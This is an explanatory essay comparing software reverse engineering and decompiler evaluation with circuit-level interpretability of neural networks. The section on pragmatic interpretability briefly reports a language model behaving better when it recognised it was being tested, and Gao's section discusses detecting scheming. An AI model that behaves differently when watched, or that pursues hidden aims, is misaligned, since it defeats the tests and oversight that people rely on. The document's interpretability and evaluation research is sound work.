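# What should count as having understood a neural network mechanism: tests from binary analysis and circuit interpretability

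## Reading a compiled program and reading a neural network

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system operates without access to its design. Security analysts do this with compiled programs, because malware, proprietary applications and old components usually reach them without source code. A newer field, mechanistic interpretability, attempts something similar with neural networks. Both fields make similar claims. For example, an analyst reports that a routine in a piece of malware decrypts its list of servers, and an interpretability researcher reports that two components of a language model together copy repeated text. The tests others can use to check such claims depend on what kind of object a program or a network is.

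### From source code to binary and back

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, using names that help human readers. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions encoded as bytes for a particular family of processors. For example, an optimising compiler for an ordinary desktop processor can turn a C function whose only line returns `price * count + 5` into seven bytes, `0F AF FE 8D 47 05 C3`. A disassembler decodes those bytes into instructions that multiply the values in two registers (small storage locations inside the processor), add five, and return. A decompiler produces something close to C again, `return a1 * a2 + 5`. This preserves the arithmetic but not the names "price" and "count", which were the only sign that the function calculates a bill with a fixed fee.

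Larger programs lose more information when compiled. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* that comments, function names and most information about data types often disappear, loops and conditionals become bare jumps, and data structures appear only as memory accesses at certain offsets. Optimisation further obscures the original structure, for instance by copying a function's body into every place that calls it. Since many different source texts can compile to the same binary, as Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, no decompiler can be guaranteed to recover the original. It can only aim to produce readable source code that behaves the same way.

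Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, trace decompilers to Maurice Halstead's work in the 1960s. The tools that analysts now use took shape much later. Hex-Rays, which made C-like output the standard, came out in 2007, and Ghidra became open source in 2019. Such a tool disassembles the code, rewrites it in a simplified intermediate language, traces how data and control move through it, infers types and then prints C-like text. Kohli and colleagues rate these classical tools highly for preserving low-level behaviour but call them brittle on heavily optimised code and on obfuscated code, which has been rewritten to be harder to analyse without changing its behaviour. Decompilers built on language models produce more readable text with sensible names, but they can also produce flawless-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the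 binary. An analyst who relies on that output is therefore relying on a hypothesis about the binary, and any errors in it carry over into the analyst's claim to understand the program.

### What a network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. A weight, or parameter, is a number, fixed by training, that sets how strongly one value in the calculation feeds into another. For example, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows weights in the image classifier InceptionV1 that link window-like shapes above and wheel-like shapes below to a unit that responds to cars. Such a unit is called a neuron, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. This neuron's activation is high for a photograph of a car and low for a photograph of a lawn.

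Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a model small enough to take apart, with one layer and about 2.9 million weights. Given ACETYLCHOLIN, it correctly predicts "E". Each logit is the sum of three contributions, which come directly from the current token and its position, from the attention heads, and from a block of neurons called the MLP. Alone, the direct route scores " Mrs" highest, the attention route "ely", and the MLP "ATION". "E" wins because all three routes score it fairly high, so no single part of the model accounts for the answer.

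An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found a clear example in a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) they had trained to copy strings. One attention step records the preceding token at every position. Another finds the earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and retrieves the token at that position. If the string was 7 3 9 and the copy so far reads 7, this lookup returns 3. Researchers call a head that performs the lookup an induction head.

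Together the two steps produce a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out a given behaviour. The usage goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. "Mechanism" is a broader term for the parts of a program or network that produce a behaviour and the way those parts interact.

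To test whether a part matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation switches a part off by replacing its activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value: zero the output of the lookup step and copying should fail. Patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input. If a value taken from a run on 7 5 9 makes the model answer 5 where it would have answered 3, that value carried the identity of the next token. (Binary analysts use "patching" for editing a program's instructions, which is a different operation.)

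### How the comparison arose

In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah asked his audience to imagine a program in which every variable, from `is_curve` to `is_dog`, had the definition "???". He meant that nobody can understand the weights before understanding the neurons they connect. A year later, Voss and colleagues likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers. In their analogy, a synthetic image showing what a neuron responds to served as an automatic variable name.

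The fullest version came in June 2022, when Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set the two subjects side by side:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Memory during a run | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron, or a direction that combines several neurons |

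The number of possible images or texts grows exponentially with their size, so nobody can learn what a network does by trying them all. The same is true of ordinary software, but people can still understand it because the code is a finite description that covers every input. Olah therefore proposed treating a network's weights as the same kind of description. He also concluded that finding the variables is arguably the central task. A reader can't understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for, and a network's activations are one long list of numbers without divisions or labels.

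In December 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published notes of a call with Itay Yona, a specialist in reverse engineering software and hardware, as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda learned that reverse engineers rarely try to turn a whole program back into source code, as he had pictured them doing. They study the part relevant to their question. The distinction between static analysis (studying code or weights without running them) and dynamic analysis (studying what happens when they run) carried over directly to neural networks. Yona illustrated dynamic analysis with the task of getting Photoshop to run without a serial number. A wrong number brings up a pop-up window, so the analyst sets a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, at every place in the program that creates pop-ups. The breakpoint that triggers leads back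 to the code that checks the number.

Florian Magin, a reverse engineer with three years of research on automated tools, replied that this description left out most of the automated tooling. Before a human looks at a binary, IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja runs an automatic analysis, which may take hours if the binary is large. The analysis produces graphs of the program's control and data flow, and further passes can then replace a complicated set of instructions with one labelled node, such as "copies a string". He doubted that manual work would be feasible without this, and thought interpretability would need its own equivalent, since small models are interesting mainly for what researchers can learn from them about large ones.

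Automation of binary analysis has since gone well beyond preparatory work. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models access to IDA Pro and two compact programs that human analysts had already worked through, then scored the write-ups on seven points of understanding for each program. For GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, the statistical analysis ruled out a shortfall of more than one point against the best human group on both programs. An early counterpart for neural networks is *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network, so its analysis is strictly static.

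### Differences that affect how anyone checks a claim

A processor's manual specifies exactly what each instruction does. A network's arithmetic is just as definite, and anyone can recompute a layer's output from its inputs, but no manual explains what the numbers mean. Binary analysts also work without variable names for what is in memory, but their problem is milder because, as Yona pointed out in Nanda's notes, software handles its inputs in standard ways. For example, a program that opens image files has to decompress them, which takes a lot of floating-point multiplication, and few other tasks do. If the image-loading code calls a block of such multiplications, that block is very probably the decompressor. With a network, by contrast, much of the work is finding out how it represents anything.

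Even the right units for analyzing a neural network are uncertain. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, observe that neurons, attention heads and whole layers do not always correspond to single computations. They had to train a separate procedure to divide the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into candidate mechanisms. So a claim about a circuit usually combines two claims that need separate evidence, that some activation represents a certain thing and that the network uses it in a certain way.

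People write programs, so an analyst can learn a great deal by considering what the programmer intended. Yona advised thinking as the programmer would have and asking which of the reasonable ways to implement a behaviour this person picked. A programmer may also try to mislead the analyst. Training, however, has no intentions to reconstruct. It adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a measure of prediction error, and can leave behind parts that serve no purpose. In the tiny model of Turner and colleagues, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output makes "utions" more likely, although that token never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It probably arises because the model fits many connections into a small number of dimensions, and some come out large by accident.

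A binary also contains junk, mostly from compilers and standard libraries, and experienced analysts learn to recognise it. In a network, a connection's size doesn't reliably show whether it is junk. Turner and colleagues rewrote their model as direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. When they deleted the 70% of connections that least affected its predictions, loss rose by only 0.01 nats (the model's final training loss was about 3.3). Choosing which connections to delete by size gave far worse results. With either method, the connections that help the model outnumbered its original weights.

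A rewritten program can match the original exactly. Abusabha and Hwang describe a system called Decompetition, which counts decompilation as perfect when the recovered source compiles to the same bytes as the original binary. The source recovered from the seven-byte function above, `return a1 * a2 + 5`, meets this standard because it compiles to the same seven bytes with the same compiler and settings. Equivalence is a weaker but still exact standard that requires the same output on every input in a stated range.

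Accounts of networks seldom get that far, although it is possible in principle for some models. Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer of the GPT-2 type can be translated into a program with identical outputs, provided that one of its rescaling steps behaves linearly. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translation ran to 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three, but the pruned program only had to agree with the model on at least 90% of inputs. They found no short program for models that failed on strings longer than those in their training, perhaps because those models contain none.

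Explanations of larger models fit less closely, and researchers report how good the fit is. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, judged a circuit in GPT-2 small on its faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour), completeness (whether it contains all the parts the network uses) and minimality (whether it is free of parts the behaviour does not need). The results supported their explanation but also exposed gaps in it. Anyone judging such a claim has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, which is unnecessary with a byte-for-byte match.

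Programs and networks can both be run as often as one likes, but the interpretability researcher has the advantage of being able to read and change every weight and activation, on any input. Voss and colleagues remark that neuroscientists would greatly value such access to a brain. It matters because reading the weights alone can lead to a wrong account. In the model of Turner and colleagues, one feature becomes active at line breaks in computer code. Attention to code-like tokens earlier in the text switches it on, while direct negative weights hold it down at other kinds of white space. The weights alone suggest that the feature tracks position in the text, because its largest positive incoming weights come from position. Measurements over 271 stretches of text showed that position reaches the feature by two routes, one direct and one through attention, which very nearly cancel.

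## Saying exactly what has been understood

The claim "this circuit copies repeated text" is too vague to test. A tester has to know what behaviour it refers to (does a copy with one word changed count?), which inputs it covers, how detailed the account is meant to be, and how much error its author will accept. If any of these is missing, the author can explain away almost any failure. If the circuit breaks on long strings, the author can say the claim covered only short ones, and if it gets a fifth of cases wrong, that the account was only meant to be rough. Professional program analysts rarely state all four parts, but the task they are doing determines most of them.

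### What malware analysts look for

In *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professionals at 18 companies and sorted them into three tiers by the indicators of compromise (traces of malicious activity) that each analyst extracts.

| Tier | What the analyst extracts | Main objectives | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File hashes, IP addresses, domain names | Block samples that have appeared before | 1 |
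| 2 | Traces on the computer and network, and the attackers' tools | Describe malicious behaviour, label malware families, write reports | 12 |
| 3 | Tactics, techniques and procedures | Track how attackers run their campaigns | 7 |

The remaining participant described too little of his work to classify. The only analyst in tier 1 extracts readable strings from a program and adds its hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's bytes) and any domain names to a blocklist. This requires no knowledge of how the program works. A tier 2 analyst said some of his customers want a list of the malware's capabilities, such as logging keystrokes or taking screenshots. One tier 3 participant reconstructs the protocol that malware uses to communicate with its operators' servers, then uses it to collect information from those servers. All three could truthfully say they had understood a sample, but they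 would mean very different things.

For malware, the range of inputs includes the machine it runs on. Some samples check the language or time zone and do nothing harmful outside their target region, so one analyst runs the same sample as if from several parts of the world. Fifteen participants run a sample for less than five minutes, mainly because computing resources are limited. Four in tiers 2 and 3 tend to let samples run for hours, and three in tier 3 conduct studies that last months. If an analyst sees nothing malicious in a five-minute run on one virtual machine, that finding applies only to those five minutes on that machine.

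Analysts are least explicit about error. Botacin (2024), in *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, surveyed another 21 professionals. Five always run a sample more than once, eight typically do, and the other eight usually run it once. Botacin concludes that many know a sample may have hidden paths but have no established method for deciding when to look further, so they rely on intuition. They do have a sense of which errors matter for the job. One respondent, who reuses pieces of decompiled malware elsewhere, said that "function correctness is important, but whole code correctness is not." Another said that knowing where a sample came from matters for responding to an incident but not for writing a detection rule.

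### From a hunch to an experiment

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, studied how such goals turn into specific questions. They asked 16 experienced reverse engineers, some who analyse malware and others who look for vulnerabilities, to recreate a recent project while explaining their decisions. The work fell into three phases. In the overview, almost everyone listed the program's text strings and its calls to the operating system and libraries. Next, they scanned promising components for familiar patterns. Finally, they ran focused experiments, each to test one hypothesis or answer one question, and used the results to return to scanning with better questions.

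Thirteen of the 16 people tested their hypotheses by running the program under chosen conditions. One suspected that the program would reach some potentially vulnerable code only if it received two input files with a certain string in the first line. She supplied such files, ran the program in a debugger and inspected the memory at that point in the code.

Another analyst wanted to know whether a program could ever read a piece of memory before anything had been written to it. He followed the four possible paths through the function that was supposed to fill it. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two returned an error value that made the program exit before the read. The answer was therefore no. This claim is narrow but exact, since it holds for every input with no tolerated error, and he established it by reading a tiny part of the program.

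Participants read in more or less detail depending on the question. Several preferred decompiled code, although they knew it was sometimes wrong, because they recognised the typical mistakes. One suspects the decompiler when he sees an infinite loop that makes no sense. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines one by one. One participant started reading a short function in a card game and stopped as soon as he noticed it counting from 0 to 51, because he could tell it was setting up a deck.

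In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itay Yona calls fully rigorous reverse engineering "a massive waste of time". He explains that analysts start with strong expectations and only need enough data to choose between a few educated guesses. But vulnerabilities, he adds, often depend on small details, such as whether a function takes short or long integers and how it converts between them, so analysts have to be exact about those.

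### What a circuit paper fixes

Interpretability researchers make the same choices when they pick prompts, a metric and a unit of analysis, though they may report them only in an appendix. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that circuit studies don't formally define tasks such as "addition" and instead use a dataset of example prompts to represent the task. The standard procedure scores every edge (a connection between two components) on each prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness on held-out prompts, generally at least 80%.

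They compute faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one, G is the full network, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the network with the whole circuit ablated too. If the full network favours the correct answer by 4, the ablated one by 0 and the circuit by 3.2, the circuit scores 0.8. The score can exceed 1, when the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the network does. On a set of prompts, then, an overshoot on some can hide a shortfall on others.

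A high score also does not show that the circuit is one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, as good as or better than the specialised circuits on their own tasks. Most of its edges came from those two circuits. Someone who had seen only the mixed dataset and the scores might have concluded that the model uses one general mechanism for both tasks.

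The same thing can happen within a task. Across three models, the researchers compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter but asked for the same thing. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in seven. "The circuit for entity binding" is therefore an incomplete description without the prompts used to find it. A one-way transfer could also mean that one mechanism contains the other, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model uses separate mechanisms in every pair where transfer failed in at least one direction.

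Selecting prompts by outcome narrows a claim further. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests its circuits on 100 examples that the model answers correctly. This is a sensible way to study how a model succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the same circuit produces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's answers with the model's and reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit would lose points for answering correctly where the model errs, which is appropriate if the claim is about what the model does.

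The choice of metric can even decide which of two circuits looks better. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports results under several ablation methods because changing the method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding techniques. Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do alone. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that it doesn't show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore scores sufficiency and necessity separately. It also compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This rules out luck, but beating random edges is a weak test of an explanation.

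The unit of analysis sets the level of detail. An account whose smallest parts are attention heads can be right about which heads matter without explaining what happens inside them.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about how much of a network they should try to understand. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, announced that the team had dropped complete reverse engineering as its goal. Four days later Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing for himself, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

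The pragmatic case draws on the DeepMind team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features that people can hopefully interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a limited number of features reconstructed the activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error meant in practice. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. It now asks each project for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on a problem expected in future ones. The task can be as simple as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect.

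DeepMind's main example shows what partial understanding can achieve. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to awareness of being evaluated from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of the model. DeepMind says the direction might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and so have caused some of the increase, but considers this unlikely.

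Gao's case is strongest where we can't use a model's behaviour to decide between hypotheses, such as whether it is scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This can leave wrong assumptions in place for a long time, whereas a debugger exposes many of them at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters if future systems differ a lot from current ones.

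Gao also rejects the claim that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from its explanation, and checks whether the model performs worse. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this general kind, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. His group's recent circuits contain about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas the well-known GPT-2 small circuit for identifying indirect objects has more than two dozen whole attention heads. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret.

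Both positions have drawn serious objections. A commenter on Gao's post argued that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. If the ambitious side settles for good but fallible arguments, the commenter saw little reason to keep calling it ambitious. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible and that it has no watertight definition, although the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, has proposed one based on estimates made from the weights.

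On the other side, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overheads that black-box methods avoid. If both are judged by the same task score, only work that beats the baseline will survive, whether or not it led to any understanding. A critic in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have passed a test of expected impact within ten years. The DeepMind team answers "Maybe?" to the charge that it has given up, since in a technical sense it has given up on complete reverse engineering, though not on making AI safe.

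### How far the analysts' example carries

Malware analysis supports the pragmatic side less than it seems to. Its experts think it wasteful to understand everything in a program, even though their field is older than interpretability and machine instructions have exact definitions. But they can stop early because their question is narrow and its answer is usually positive. Once an analyst has seen a program contact a server, the analyst knows that it can, whatever the unread code does.

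Hidden behaviours can disprove the claim that a program does nothing else, and analysts have much more trouble finding them. Botacin's respondents said that when they had to find a trigger, the condition that sets off hidden behaviour, they struggled for lack of skill in 45% of cases on average and for lack of time in 56%. When running a sample reveals nothing, several of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed read its code, which is slow. Many safety claims are also negative, such as "This model has no hidden goal", and success on a proxy task supports that claim only indirectly.

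Analysts can also safely skip code they recognise as coming from a compiler or a standard library. Networks have fewer parts that researchers can recognise and skip in this way, and DeepMind lists self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled one, among the obstacles to clean experiments. Yona expects beginners to learn registers and loops thoroughly before they take shortcuts. In his 2022 comments on their call, Nanda said interpretability was mostly at that earlier stage, when researchers build intuitions by taking small systems apart in detail. This supports doing some ambitious work, at least on small models.

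So the analysts' practice supports setting narrow goals and stopping when they are met, but not when the claim is about everything a system might do. It also offers no ready-made standard for how much error is acceptable. Introducing an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through. That is at least a specific tolerance, but nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts from which to calculate the percentage, and the missing 10% could include an important one.

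### A vague claim made testable

Suppose a researcher writes, "We have found the circuit that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses to keep track of what is in which box." With the choices that Rai and colleagues made in their experiments, this could become:

> The 5% of edges with the highest attribution scores have a faithfulness of at least 0.8 on 200 held-out prompts that list objects in boxes and ask for the first object listed. Faithfulness is measured by the logit difference between the correct object and a wrong one, when the activations on all edges outside this 5% come from prompts with a different answer.

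The behaviour is now a preference for one object over another, and the inputs are prompts of a single type. The claim describes the mechanism only down to the edges between components, and it fails if its faithfulness score drops below 0.8. It doesn't cover whether the intact model depends on these edges, which would need a removal test. Rai and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.93 for the first-object circuit, so the claim passes. The same circuit scored 0.27 on prompts that ask for the eighth object.

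## Rebuilding the mechanism and comparing its outputs

The most direct way to check an explanation of some code is to write a program from the explanation, run it and the original code on the same inputs, and compare the outputs. If an analyst explains how a routine decrypts a list of server addresses, anyone can check whether a short Python script based on that explanation produces the same addresses. How much a match proves depends on which inputs were compared. For neural networks, it also depends on whether the claim is about the network's outputs or about how it computes them.

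### A disguised addition

Obfuscators often hide simple arithmetic in expressions that mix ordinary sums with bitwise operations, which act on the binary digits of numbers one position at a time. XOR gives 1 where two digits differ, and AND gives 1 where both are 1. The standard example, which Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic*, also use, replaces x + y with

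(x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

For x = 13 and y = 11, or 1101 and 1011 in binary, the XOR is 0110, which is 6, and the AND is 1001, which is 9. The expression gives 6 + 2 × 9 = 24, the same as 13 + 11. It also works when the sum is too big for the register. An 8-bit register stores numbers up to 255 and reduces larger results to their remainder after division by 256. For 200 and 100, the XOR is 172 and the AND is 64, so the expression gives 172 + 128 = 300, which the register stores as 44. Adding 200 and 100 directly also leaves 44.

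These two checks prove little, because XOR alone also gives the right sum for 1 and 2, for 4 and 8, and for any other pair of numbers that don't both have a 1 in the same binary position. Only about one in 10,000 random pairs of 32-bit numbers is like this, so random tests would quickly reveal that someone had mistaken XOR for addition, but a few small numbers picked by hand might not.

The proof follows the way people add on paper. In any column, two binary digits add up to 0, 1 or 2. XOR gives the digit that stays in the column, and AND gives the carry, which counts double because it moves one column to the left. Since this is true of every column, it holds for whole numbers of any length. For 32-bit numbers, the proof covers about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take roughly 585 years to test at a billion pairs per second.

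Bathie and colleagues built a tool that recovers the simple expression from outputs alone. It tries candidates in order of size until one reproduces 16 examples with random 32-bit inputs. They treat a match on all 16 as equivalence, because a wrong formula is very unlikely to match by chance. This assumption is reasonable for their benchmark of 2,340 randomly generated expressions, but not for code written by an adversary. If a program adds correctly except when x has one particular value, the chance that 16 random inputs include that value is about four in a billion. The search also slows quickly as expressions grow. With a minute for each expression, the tool solved nearly all those with up to 11 operators and variables, and none with more than 16.

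### From a few test inputs to identical bytes

The weakest version of the test compares the two programs on inputs the analyst has chosen. It proves only that they agree on those inputs, but it takes almost no effort and catches many errors. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) asked language models of early 2025 to reconstruct a small C function from obfuscated machine code. When its input n is divisible by 4, the function returns (n OR K) × (n XOR 2), where K is a fixed number. GPT-4.5 first wrote (n OR K) × ((n OR K) XOR 2). This looks plausible but is wrong for every n divisible by 4, so a single test with n = 4 would have exposed the error.

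A stricter version is to recompile the reconstructed source and run it against the tests that came with the original program. The source must then be complete enough to build and run, and someone other than the analyst has chosen the inputs. This takes a lot of preparation, since real functions depend on data types and helper functions that the decompiler may not have recovered.

Most recent work on language models as decompilers measures success at this level. Abusabha and Hwang describe recompilability, which several studies score by whether the code compiles. Re-executability also requires the code to run and pass the tests. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) scores readability, recompilability and functionality separately. A language model judges readability, and a model gets up to 50 attempts to repair code that doesn't compile. *Decaf* (2026) compares outputs and changes to the program's state,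 and calls this an approximation of functional correctness. The approximation can be poor, because a function that just returns a simple value can pass some of the test sets in ExeBench, a widely used collection of C functions with tests (*Revisiting Re-executability*, 2026).

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how often decompiled functions pass their tests but behave differently from the originals. For each function, they used a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. They ran the original and decompiled versions on these inputs and compared return values, bytes written and global variables. A function failed if the two versions differed on any input. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every test supplied with them, 4.9% failed. In 77% of these failures, nothing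 crashed but the output was different.

One of their examples is `decode6`, which converts an index into a position in an image divided into bands six columns wide, with a last band that may be narrower. None of its ten supplied tests covers the last band. The versions produced by the language-model decompilers SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile passed all ten, but matched the original on only 70 and 66 of 100 generated inputs, respectively. SK2Decompile had used one variable for both the usual band width of six and the width of the current band. For index 100 in an image 16 wide and 8 high, two full bands come first, so the last band starts at column 12 and is four columns wide. The original returns column 12, row 6. SK2Decompile's version also uses a width of four for the two earlier bands, so it returns column 8, row −2.

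Using LLM4Decompile to rewrite Ghidra's output for 291 functions from real GitHub libraries raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that matched the original on every input from 74% to 62%. A researcher who measured only recompilability would have preferred the less accurate output.

The errors can also hide the vulnerabilities a security analyst is looking for. On functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, 183 of LLM4Decompile's versions compiled, and 25 of them no longer crashed on the input that crashes the original, so an analyst who looked for the bug by running them would have missed it. Ghidra's own output never lost a crash, although far less of it compiled. Ghidra leaves visible placeholders where it can't resolve something, whereas the language models tend to invent something to fill the gap. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those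 with an invented field, type or function call diverged from the original, compared with 20% of the rest.

These rates are minimums, because a fuzzer also misses some inputs. In the three collections that came with tests, 1.2% of the decompiled functions failed a supplied test but matched the original on every input the fuzzer generated.

A solver can compare two programs without depending on chosen inputs. The analyst uses it to search for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the programs are equivalent within the range covered by the search. This is easy for the disguised addition but much harder for programs with loops and branches, because the number of possible paths can grow very rapidly. In practice, analysts therefore restrict the search.

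*TraceLift* (Fu and Gao, 2026) combined such a restricted proof with testing. Fu and Gao used functions from 12 cryptographic and hashing families, hidden under several layers of obfuscation, including disguised arithmetic, branches that never execute and code that rewrites itself while running. Their tool records a run of the binary, removes instructions that don't affect the output, and gives the rest to a small language model (7 billion parameters), which writes source code. The source code counted as correct only if a solver showed it was equivalent to the original on the recorded execution, for inputs of a fixed length, and it also matched the original on 100 unseen inputs. The model recovered none of 12 functions in a single attempt from the static code, and none when the only feedback was differences in the final output. With the full method, it recovered 11 within three rounds of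 repair.

The improvement came largely from comparing intermediate values. In one example, the function XORs each byte with hexadecimal 5A, adds the byte's position, rotates the bits three places to the left and adds the result to a running total. The binary adds the position by computing (u XOR v) + 2(u AND v), which the solver proves equal to u + v. The tool cut the 854 recorded instructions to 17. The model's first reconstruction left out the rotation. In the first pass through the loop, the original produced D2 and the reconstruction produced 5A. The tool reported that rotating 5A by three places gives D2, and the model then fixed the mistake. Comparing only the final outputs would have helped much less, because in functions like these a single error changes about half of the output bits after four or more rounds.

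Eleven out of 12 is a strong result on a small set, but the criterion can miss some behavior. For example, if a function behaved differently on inputs of another length, the proof wouldn't cover that behavior, and 100 tests might not trigger it.

The strictest test is whether the reconstructed source recompiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. *Decaf* reports this alongside its test results. Identical bytes guarantee identical behaviour on every input, including crashes and arithmetic overflow, without any tests or solver. But the analyst needs the right compiler, version and settings, and correct source can fail because of a harmless difference, such as the use of another register. A match also doesn't show that anyone has understood the program, since a C file that contains the original machine code as a block of raw bytes would pass. Somebody still has to judge whether the source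 is an explanation.

### Programs extracted from transformers

Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of test if they have a language for writing down what a transformer does. One candidate is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose operations correspond to a transformer's. One selects positions in the text, another combines the information at those positions, and others transform the values at each position. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into working transformers. This gives researchers networks whose mechanism they know in advance.

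Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to produce many pairs of programs and weights, then trained a model to recover the program from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program. Scoring only exact matches would therefore have rejected many programs that were written differently but did the same thing, just as byte comparison rejects binaries with harmless differences. However, the results provide little evidence about ordinary networks, because Tracr produces weights in an unusually simple form.

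Huang and colleagues worked with small transformers that had learned their tasks through normal training. Their three-line program finds the most frequent character in a string by giving each character a score equal to the number of times it occurs and choosing the character with the highest score.

They scored each program by its match accuracy, the share of random inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction. Where an answer consists of many tokens, the top prediction must match at every scored position, so one different token in a long copied string makes the whole input a mismatch. They say they chose their 90% threshold for success "based on common sense". The networks had trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and the comparison used inputs of up to 150. They could extract a program for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some network handled the longer inputs.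 They also tried 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), where the network had to predict every symbol that could legally come next. Networks handled longer inputs on 14 of these, and decompilation succeeded for nine.

The 90% threshold is far more lenient than the standard in the decompiler comparison by Liu and colleagues, where a function fails if it differs on a single input. A program that matched a network on 95 of 100 inputs would pass the 90% threshold but fail the decompiler test. A given percentage is also easier to reach on some tasks than on others. If the only possible answers are 0 and 1 and both are equally common, a program that always answers 0 matches an accurate network half the time, whereas a program is very unlikely to copy a long string correctly by chance. And because the score considers only the top prediction, the program and the network can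 assign very different probabilities to it and still match.

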